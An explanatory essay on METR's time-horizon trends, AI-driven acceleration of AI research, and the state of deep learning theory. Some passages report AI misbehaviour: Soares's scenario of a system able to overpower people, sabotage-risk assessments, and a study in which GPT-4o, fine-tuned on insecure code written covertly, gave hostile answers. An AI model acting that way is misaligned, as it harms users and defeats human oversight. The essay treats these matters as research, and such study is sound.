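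In March 2025, METR reported that the longest time horizon had been doubling about every seven months since 2019. In January 2026, METR increased the number of tasks from 170 to 228 and recalculated the doubling time.

| Models released | Doubling time, old tasks | Doubling time, new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with old estimates for the earliest models) |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
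| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Over two years, doubling times of 196, 131 and 89 days multiply the time horizon by about 13, 48 and nearly 300, so the choice of starting year matters a great deal. The choice of tasks does too. The new tasks raised GPT-5's time horizon from 138 to 214 minutes and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 from 8.5 to 3.6 minutes. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human times, and METR estimated the rest.

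METR fits an exponential curve instead of a logistic one because it has seen no slowdown, and because tiny differences in early data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling, as in the example of the two formulas. That sensitivity is a good reason not to publish an estimated ceiling, but it isn't evidence that no ceiling exists.

A trend can also continue beyond what a test can measure. By May 2026, METR was warning that time horizons above 16 hours were unreliable because its tasks were too easy. Understanding AI describes the same problem with MMLU, an older test of general knowledge. Scores rose from 43.9% for GPT-3 to 90.2% for GPT-4.1, then stopped near 93% because about 6.5% of the questions contain errors. Someone who looked only at the scores might have concluded that the models had stopped improving.

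METR's next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), came out in November and added longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models continued to improve quickly on tasks where a computer can check the answer, but did worse on tasks that require judgement. For example, METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful. One trend line therefore can't describe both kinds of work.

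### When AI does the research

Trends in AI ability have already changed speed at least once. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of AI ability, including METR's, and found that three had accelerated. The best fit for those three was a pair of straight lines, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as other models. But several other curves fitted nearly as well, so Epoch could not give a precise growth rate. A separate Epoch AI analysis dates the change to April 2024 on Epoch's own index and October 2024 on METR's measure.

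METR has since reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. On 5 November 2026, it estimated that the company's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, according to passages Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems develop their own successors.) On Anthropic's index of benchmark scores, the rate was 1.9 times the earlier one, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

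METR thought that most of the acceleration in October 2026 came from using AI to do the research, and was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's rough estimate of AI's share as 80%. It also reports that the comparison might exaggerate the change, because the index covers tasks that are easy to check and because progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't examine it.

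A trend in AI progress may not hold once AI speeds up research, as an invented example shows. Suppose people do all the research, and a system's ability doubles every six months. Then AI starts to help, and each doubling of ability makes research 20% faster. The next doublings take 6, 5, 4.2 and 3.5 months. The total time stays below 36 months however many doublings there are, so this pattern would give infinite ability at three years and must fail before then.

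Now suppose that each doubling also takes 20% more research than the one before, because the easy ideas run out. The two effects cancel, and each doubling still takes six months. Which of these happens depends on how much AI speeds up research and how quickly research gets harder. Even a smooth trend from years when people did nearly all the work can't show how much AI speeds up research. METR saw no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the following 12 months, but was not confident, because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the investigation.

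Other regularities should depend less on who does the research. If an AI system designs a network and trains it by full-batch gradient descent, a minimum is still stable only if its sharpness is below 2/*η*. If the system invents a new training rule, that threshold may no longer apply, but someone can repeat the calculation for the new rule, which nobody can do for a doubling time of 131 days.

### The argument that safety needs a mature science

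In 2023 Nate Soares used the difficulty of extrapolation to argue that people can't make very capable AI safe without a much better science of how it thinks. The argument goes roughly like this:

1. An AI system capable enough to overpower people will have options that no earlier system had.
2. Tests can't fully reproduce those options, so good behaviour in tests is evidence about a different situation.
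3. Connecting the two situations takes a theory that predicts what the system would do in the new one.
4. Nobody has such a theory, and new theories often fail the first time people rely on them in unfamiliar conditions.

Soares compares such tests to making someone the pretend dictator of a town. The townspeople can still overpower a pretend dictator, so good behaviour in that role is weak evidence of what the person would do with an army. Soares also says that in a mature science, researchers could write by hand small programs that do some of what trained networks do, and predict strange failures before anyone had seen them.

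The third premise is the most doubtful if it requires a detailed theory of the system's thinking. A law about behaviour as a whole might be enough, just as engineers can rely on the pressure of a gas without tracking its molecules. But the law would have to hold in situations nobody has tested, and fitting it to past behaviour can't show that it does. Soares's argument is therefore strong against relying on fitted trends alone, but weaker against a law when someone has derived the range of situations in which it holds.

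An example from biology gives some reason to hope that findings about today's networks may carry over to much more capable ones. From the 1940s, researchers known as the phage group studied viruses that infect bacteria, because these were the simplest things they could find that reproduce. Their work helped to show that genes are made of DNA, in people as well as in viruses.

One critic of this analogy replies that the phage group already knew a lot about humans and other animals, so it knew what to look for. AI researchers are more like an alien who has seen only the bacterium *E. coli* and wants to work out what the intelligent animals on Earth are like. The alien might conclude that these animals reproduce by splitting in two and find their way mainly by sensing chemicals.

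The alien would be wrong about both, but right to expect DNA and almost the same genetic code. Nothing about the bacterium shows which findings will carry over, but studying a second, very different organism would help. Many yeasts reproduce by growing buds, so studying yeast would have cast doubt on splitting but not on DNA. Comparing very different networks can help in the same way. But *E. coli* and people share an ancestor, and future AI systems will share less with today's if they are trained by a new method.

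### Testing every generation

Developers may not need laws that extend so far. They can test each new generation of systems, state the range over which a law has held, and rely on it only for the next step. In the example of the two formulas, the predictions for year 15 differ by a factor of 34, but those for year 6 are 64 and 60. Someone who measures every year will notice the bend by about year 8, when the predictions differ by a quarter.

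Some safety assessments already specify which later models their conclusions cover. In 2025 Anthropic judged that two of its models posed a very low risk of sabotage, and argued that this conclusion also applied to later models within a specified scope. METR examined the case in its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

This approach is sound when a quantity changes gradually, developers can measure it, and they can recover from a wrong prediction. The loss meets these conditions well. An ability that appears suddenly may not, and in the case Soares describes, developers might not be able to recover from the first wrong prediction. The approach also fails if people misjudge how large the next step will be. In a May 2026 review of another Anthropic risk report, METR found that the company's argument did not account for the possibility that AI could substantially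 speed up AI research.

Faster progress also leaves less time for testing. METR says that measuring one model's time horizon typically takes at least one to two weeks, even with existing tasks. Designing harder tasks and timing people on them takes longer, especially when a single task would take a skilled person several days.

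## What a theory of neural networks would have to explain

Repeated testing can show whether a law still holds for the latest networks, but not why it holds. A theory that improved on this would have to explain at least five things: why networks that can memorise their training data still do well on new examples, why gradient descent finds good solutions, which features a network learns and when, why some optimisers work better than others, and how training gives a model something like a character.

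### Networks that can memorise

In *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016), Zhang, Bengio and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training photographs in ten classes. They then gave every photograph a random label, so a frog might be labeled "truck", and trained the same networks again with the same settings.

| Network | Parameters | True labels: accuracy on new images | Random labels: accuracy on training images | Random labels: accuracy on new images |
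|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small Inception | 1.65 million | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1.39 million | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain hidden layers | 1.74 million | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |

Random labels have no relation to the images, so accuracy on new images fell to 10%, the same as guessing. But the networks still memorised the training labels almost perfectly. On ImageNet, a much larger collection, a network memorised 95.2% of about a million random labels. Networks could also memorise labels for pictures of pure noise.

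Memorising was also fairly easy. *The paper that killed deep learning theory*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong by a researcher who writes as LawrenceC, notes that it took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true labels. LawrenceC thinks the older theory would have looked better if memorising had taken 100 times as long, or failed.

That older theory is statistical learning theory, which guarantees a small gap between training error and test error when the learner chooses from a small enough set of functions. For *M* functions and *n* examples, one standard result is that, with 95% confidence, the gap for every function is at most

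√(ln(40*M*)/(2*n*)).

With 1,000 functions and 50,000 examples, the formula limits the gap to 1 percentage point. The small Inception network has about 2^(53 million) possible settings if each parameter takes 32 bits, so the formula limits its gap to 1,900 percentage points. This limit is true but useless, since no gap can exceed 100.

Theorists had hoped that the functions a network can learn in practice form a much simpler set. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) explains that the experiment undermines this hope because the networks would have fitted the random labels badly if the set were simple. The usual precautions against overfitting don't explain the results either. The Inception network reached 89.05% on the true labels with randomly cropped images and weight decay, only about three points more than without them.

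The gap between training and test accuracy was 14 points with true labels and 90 with random ones, even though the network and the training rule were the same. An explanation of this gap therefore has to refer to the data. It also has to refer to the network's design, because the three networks have similar numbers of parameters and can all memorise their training data, but their accuracy on new images ranges from 52% to 86%.

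A successful theory would predict a network's accuracy on new examples from its design and dataset. Zhang's group also randomised only some of the labels, and accuracy fell steadily as that share grew, so a theory would have to predict the whole curve. Simon and colleagues report that theorists can already predict accuracy well for networks whose features stay fixed during training, but those networks often need far more data than real ones.

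### Why gradient descent finds good solutions

Take a model with two weights,

output = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂,

and one example, with inputs 1 and 2 and correct output 5. The weights (5, 0), (−1, 3) and (1, 2) all fit it. Each weight's slope is proportional to its input, so gradient descent from zero moves *w*₂ twice as fast as *w*₁ and arrives at (1, 2). Of all the solutions, this one has the smallest sum of squares: 5, compared with 25 and 10 for the others.

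Gradient descent favors small weights in every linear model of this kind, but small weights can't be the whole explanation. When Zhang's group processed images of handwritten digits before giving them to a linear model, its weights got larger but its error on new images got smaller.

Another explanation doesn't need gradient descent. Suppose a network has 100 parameters of one bit each. A simple rule that fits the data might determine 10 of them and leave 2⁹⁰ settings for the rest, while a memorised table might determine 60 and leave 2⁴⁰. A random choice among the settings that fit the data would give the simple rule about 10¹⁵ times as often as a memorised table. With random labels, no simple rule fits, so the only settings that fit are memorised tables.

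*Deep lifts* (2026) develops this idea for deep networks. It studies a learner that picks at random from all the parameter settings that fit the data, with no preference for simplicity. The learner can still generalise, because a small network that fits the data corresponds to many large ones that also fit. Nobody could run this learner in practice, but the result suggests that generalisation is partly due to the network rather than the training rule.

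But gradient descent follows the slope from one starting point rather than picking at random, and researchers still have to show that it reaches the same kind of solution as random picking would. Simon and colleagues list ten open directions, one of which is to find out whether training minimises some exact measure of complexity, such as the size of the weights or of the smallest circuit that computes the function. To succeed, a theorist would have to name the measure and use it to predict which of several functions with equally low loss a network will learn.

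### Which features a network learns, and when

Andrew Saxe and colleagues worked out the timing for networks without nonlinear operations in 2014. In the simplest case, the network has to learn two separate patterns, and represents each as a product of two equal weights. If *u* is the product and *s* is its correct value, gradient flow gives

rate of change of *u* = 2*u*(*s* − *u*).

A product that starts near zero grows slowly at first, and grows faster if its target is larger. The table shows two products that start at 0.001, one with a target of 3 and the other with a target of 1.

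| Time | Strong pattern learned | Weak pattern learned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12% | 0.7% |
| 2 | 98% | 5% |
| 3 | 100% | 29% |
| 4 | 100% | 75% |
| 5 | 100% | 96% |

The network has almost finished learning the strong pattern before it makes much progress on the weak one. Ordinary networks also often learn simple functions before complex ones, but nobody can calculate the order for a language model.

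Researchers know more about what the first layer learns. In 2024 Adityanarayanan Radhakrishnan and colleagues found that its weights end up largest for the aspects of the input that most affect the output. In a network that predicts house prices, the weights for floor area should grow and those for the colour of the front door should shrink. The rule is often very accurate, but it relates two properties of the network after training, so researchers can't use it to predict what the network will learn.

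A forecast would also need a definition of a feature, and researchers don't agree on one. They often treat a feature as a direction in a network's internal activity, but Simon and colleagues list a precise definition as another open problem. To test a theory, researchers would use it to predict from the training text alone that a model will have a particular feature by a particular training step, and then check whether it does.

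### Why some optimisers work better

Suppose the loss has a curvature of 100 in one direction and 1 in another. The steep direction limits the learning rate to less than 0.02. At 0.01, gradient descent reaches the bottom of the steep direction in one step, but the distance left in the flat direction shrinks by only 1% per step and takes about 460 steps to fall to a hundredth of its starting value. An optimiser that took longer steps in flat directions would be much faster.

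Adam does something like this by dividing each parameter's step by the recent size of its slope. This helps most when the steep and flat directions line up with single parameters, which they don't necessarily do in a large network. Muon, a newer optimiser, rescales the update to a whole matrix of weights at once. Simon and colleagues say it is still fundamentally unclear why both consistently beat plain gradient descent on language models.

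The optimiser's settings affect both how fast a network trains and which solution it reaches. Larger learning rates and smaller batches tend to keep it in regions where the loss has lower curvature. This sometimes improves generalisation, but nobody has a general explanation of when or why. A good theory would let us predict which of two optimisers will perform better on a new network design, and identify a case in which Adam should perform worse than an alternative.

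### How training shapes a model's character

In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of an assistant writing insecure code without telling the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time to selected questions unrelated to code. This did not happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code to use in a class.

As in the random-label experiment, the network and the training rule stayed the same, and here the insecure code did too. Only the requests changed, which changed what the code implied about whoever wrote it. A theory of character would have to account for that difference.

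Some existing mathematics might help. If training changes the parameters only slightly, a training step on one example changes the output for another in proportion to the overlap between their gradients, which is the sum of the products of their matching entries. For example, gradients of (3, 1) and (2, 0) have an overlap of 6, so training on one example affects the other, while gradients of (3, 1) and (−1, 3) have an overlap of zero, so training on one has no effect on the other.

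Simon and colleagues cite evidence that fine-tuning (further training of a finished model) is close to this simple case. Researchers could therefore try to calculate how far an example of insecure code raises the probability of a hostile answer. They would still have to explain why two texts that people find dishonest in similar ways have overlapping gradients. A convincing theory would predict which narrow datasets will change a model's character, and how.

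### Learning mechanics

Simon and colleagues claim that a theory of deep learning is already emerging, and that it will be a mechanics. In training, gradients move a network through the space of possible parameters, much as forces move objects through physical space. In an interview published by Imbue, an AI company that supported the work, Daniel Kunin compared AI developers with civil engineers. Engineers design a bridge directly, but developers design the process that produces a model, so they have a harder time telling how a choice will affect the result.

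The proposal sets seven requirements for the theory:

- Fundamental: it starts from the equations of training, and eventually derives any assumptions made along the way.
- Mathematical: its claims are quantitative and unambiguous.
- Predictive: simple, repeatable experiments support it.
- Comprehensive: it covers the training process, the representations and the final weights in one account.
- Intuitive: it makes deep learning less mysterious.
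- Useful: it reduces tuning, helps people design datasets and gives AI safety work a firmer basis.
- Humble: it states where it stops working.

No existing result meets all seven. The theory of the edge of stability does well on the first three, but it covers only one aspect of training and hasn't explained why networks generalise. The rule for transferring learning rates between widths is probably the most useful result so far, but it is no more comprehensive.

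The theory would mostly describe averages over many weights and examples. Simon and colleagues prefer accurate predictions of typical behaviour to guarantees about the worst case. That approach suits the question of why networks generalise, because test accuracy is an average, but it suits questions about a model's character less well. If a model does something dangerous at one token in 10,000, and its loss on that token changes by 5, its average loss changes by only 0.0005. A forecast that is 0.2% off for a loss of 2 has an error of 0.004, which is eight times as large.

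Much of the work also relies on what Simon and colleagues call the Discretization Hypothesis. According to this hypothesis, a finite network approximates an infinite one, and making it larger mainly reduces the approximation error. Similarly, a weather model divides the atmosphere into a grid, and a finer grid brings the model closer to the real, continuous atmosphere. If the hypothesis is right, theorists could study the infinite network instead of networks of every size. Nobody has made the hypothesis precise, but researchers could refute it by showing that being finite gives networks some general benefit they couldn't get any other way.

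Simon and colleagues expect a theory to settle their ten open directions within a decade. Several concern the facts above, including complexity, features, curvature and optimisers. Another is about which statistics of natural data a network learns from. None is about character, which they assign to a different level of study.

### Physics, biology and psychology

Simon and colleagues liken the three levels to physics (learning mechanics), biology (mechanistic interpretability) and psychology (the study of a model's behaviour). James Simon argued in the Imbue interview that people need more than one level, because thinking would be very difficult to explain with quantum physics alone, but nobody could explain why neurons fire without atomic physics.

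Some researchers doubt that neural networks have separate levels. If networks do have them, researchers still have to explain how the levels connect. In physics, the connection is often a formula. For example, the temperature of a gas is proportional to the average kinetic energy of its molecules, so physicists can turn laws about molecules into laws about temperature.

Small networks that do clock arithmetic provide the best example in deep learning. On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 = 2. One way to get this answer is to turn the numbers into angles, 270° and 150°, and add them to get 420°, which is the same as 60°, or 2 o'clock. In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues analysed a small Transformer that had learned to add on a 113-hour clock, and found that it used angles too. This mechanism had formed gradually, well before the network's accuracy on new sums suddenly rose. Other researchers, including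 Kunin, have since studied mathematically why training produces such features. For this task, researchers have connected training to a mechanism and the mechanism to behaviour.

Doing the same for a language model would mean checking several assumptions that interpretability researchers usually make. They assume that features are directions, that each mechanism sits in a particular part of the network, that only a few features are active at once, and that complex mechanisms are built from simpler ones. A theory of training could show when these assumptions hold.

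The connection to psychology is harder because traits such as honesty have no agreed measure. Researchers would need to find an internal quantity they can adjust to change the trait, and theorists would then have to predict that quantity from the training data.

### Other frameworks

Statistical learning theory could explain generalisation, but not which features a network learns. After 2016, theorists tried guarantees based on properties of the trained network, such as the size of its weights, because these properties differ between networks trained on true labels and networks trained on random ones. *the other paper that killed deep learning theory*, also by LawrenceC, describes how Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter tested these guarantees in 2019. As they trained small networks on more handwritten digits, the error on new digits fell, but the guaranteed limits on the gap between that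 error and the training error rose.

Nagarajan and Kolter also constructed an example of what can go wrong. Each input contains a weak signal and a lot of random noise, and during training the classifier learns the signal and memorises the noise. Suppose a positive score means a correct answer, the signal contributes 0.5, and memorised noise contributes 1.

| Input | Signal | Noise | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
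| Training example | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 |
| New example | 0.5 | About 0 | About 0.5 |
| Training example with its noise reversed | 0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

The classifier gets new examples right but every reversed example wrong, and the reversed set is just as likely to be drawn as the original one. The usual kind of guarantee has to hold for nearly every possible training set, so it must allow for a gap of almost 100 percentage points between accuracy on the training set and accuracy on new examples, even though the classifier generalises well.

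A commenter on LawrenceC's first post replies that textbooks already had guarantees that favour simple functions, and that theorists only needed the right measure of simplicity. Information-theoretic accounts offer one, the length of a compressed description. For a function that someone can describe in *k* bits, a guarantee of this kind limits the gap to about

√((0.69*k* + 3.7)/(2*n*)).

If a network trained on 50,000 true labels could be compressed to 1,000 bits, the limit would be 8 percentage points. Fifty thousand random labels in ten classes contain about 166,000 bits, so a network that has memorised them can't be compressed to much less than that, and the limit would be more than 100 points. The formula therefore distinguishes the two cases, as it should. But real networks may not compress as far as 1,000 bits, and Simon and colleagues point out that the account doesn't yet explain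 how training compresses a network.

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, starts from the shape of the loss surface. Suppose a model has two parameters, *a* and *b*, which each range from −1 to 1. If the loss is *a*² + *b*², it is below 0.0001 in an area of only 0.0003. If the loss is (*ab*)², it is zero whenever either parameter is zero, and the low-loss area is about 0.22. The learning coefficient *λ* measures how quickly the low-loss region shrinks as the permitted loss falls. It is 1 in the first case and ½ in the second, so two parameters can count as one. A Bayesian learner, which weighs all parameter settings by how well they fit, gives the most weight to the region with the lowest value of *nL* + *λ* ln *n*, where *L* is the loss and *n* is the number of examples. If one region has a loss of 0.10 and a *λ* of 5, and another has a loss of 0.05 and a *λ* of 50, the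 simpler region has more weight up to about 8,100 examples, and the more accurate one has more after that. Researchers in developmental interpretability expect networks to go through similar stages in real training, moving from broad, simple regions to narrower, more accurate ones.

In *The Shallow Reality of 'Deep Learning Theory'*, Jesse Hoogland expects a useful theory to build on this framework. It could explain the order in which features appear and why large networks don't have to overfit. The main objection, which commenters raise on LawrenceC's post *Maybe I was too harsh on deep learning theory (three days ago)*, is that gradient descent isn't a Bayesian learner. Even a commenter who defends the theory says it shows that large models can generalise, not why they do. Another suspects that terms the formula leaves out matter more than *λ* ln *n* with realistic amounts of data.

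Mechanistic interpretability is the only one of these frameworks that aims to explain what a particular network does. It could show which parts of a model produce a hostile answer, but it usually starts from the finished network and doesn't explain why those parts formed during training. Statistical physics resembles learning mechanics more than it competes with it. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (Huang and Deng, 2026) treats representation learning as a collective effect, like a phase transition in a material.

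### Would the theory be broad or useful?

LawrenceC reviewed the learning mechanics proposal in *Quick Paper Review* (April 2026) and was more convinced that there will be some theory than that it will be broad or useful. According to the review, the research has mostly explained facts that people already knew. The main exception is the scaling of hyperparameters, which simple toy models can also justify. Engineers had also told LawrenceC that such academic theories hadn't helped them with language models. Simon said in the Imbue interview that developers used the learning-rate rule a lot around the time of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Both accounts could be right if developers use that rule and little else from the research.

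The objection about breadth is harder to answer, because Simon and colleagues accept the facts behind it. Learning mechanics isn't meant to find the algorithm a particular network has learned, so it wouldn't be enough on its own to check a model for dangerous behaviour. LawrenceC concludes that even if learning mechanics succeeded completely, it would fall short of the paper's title, *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*.

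A commenter replied that sophisticated theories of learning have had trouble explaining the best language models, which suggests that the missing complexity is in the data. The comment compares this to materials, where almost anything can behave like a gas, but the stress at which a piece of metal breaks depends on the details of the sample. The commenter concluded that researchers should work out which properties of networks depend on the details of the data.

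LawrenceC answered that the random-label experiment had already shown in 2016 that a theory must refer to the data. Later failed attempts with more elaborate mathematics add little to that. Simple toy models of superposition, by contrast, led to tools that at least one leading AI company uses. LawrenceC also argued that a theory must include the learner, since a rock doesn't generalise however much data it gets.

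The no-free-lunch theorems, which the commenter had cited, support including both. As with Roberts's nine-pixel images, no method can beat guessing on new examples if every way of labelling them is equally likely. A method can do better only if some labellings are more likely than others and it favours those.

Another commenter compared today's theorists to physicists before the Second World War who wanted to know whether the Sun would explode. Those physicists had no tools that explained the Sun, but they were on the right track. LawrenceC replied that they knew much more than deep learning theorists do. By the 1930s they knew what the Sun was made of, and that a helium nucleus weighs about 0.7% less than the four hydrogen nuclei that form it, which pointed to the source of the Sun's energy. Scaling laws resemble the statistical patterns that astronomers had found among stars, but nobody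 has an equally good idea of how training produces capable systems.

A few days after the review, LawrenceC partly changed position. The learning-rate rule turned out to build on earlier work by a team at Google Brain on how signals travel through very wide networks, though it had seemed to be the work of one brilliant individual. That made it better evidence that theory can accumulate. LawrenceC still thought nobody had explained why large networks generalise, which features they learn or why particular designs work.

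The review's most basic challenge, in the reply about data, was whether there is any reason to think an adequate explanation exists. The answer may differ from one fact to another. In the random-label experiment, accuracy fell steadily as the share of random labels grew, so there is at least a simple curve to explain, even if the explanation needs a long description of photographs. Nobody has found a comparable curve for character. Betley's result might follow from a general principle about what networks infer from examples. Or it might depend on thousands of separate associations in the training text between insecure code and malicious people, in which case the best available explanation could be a list of them.
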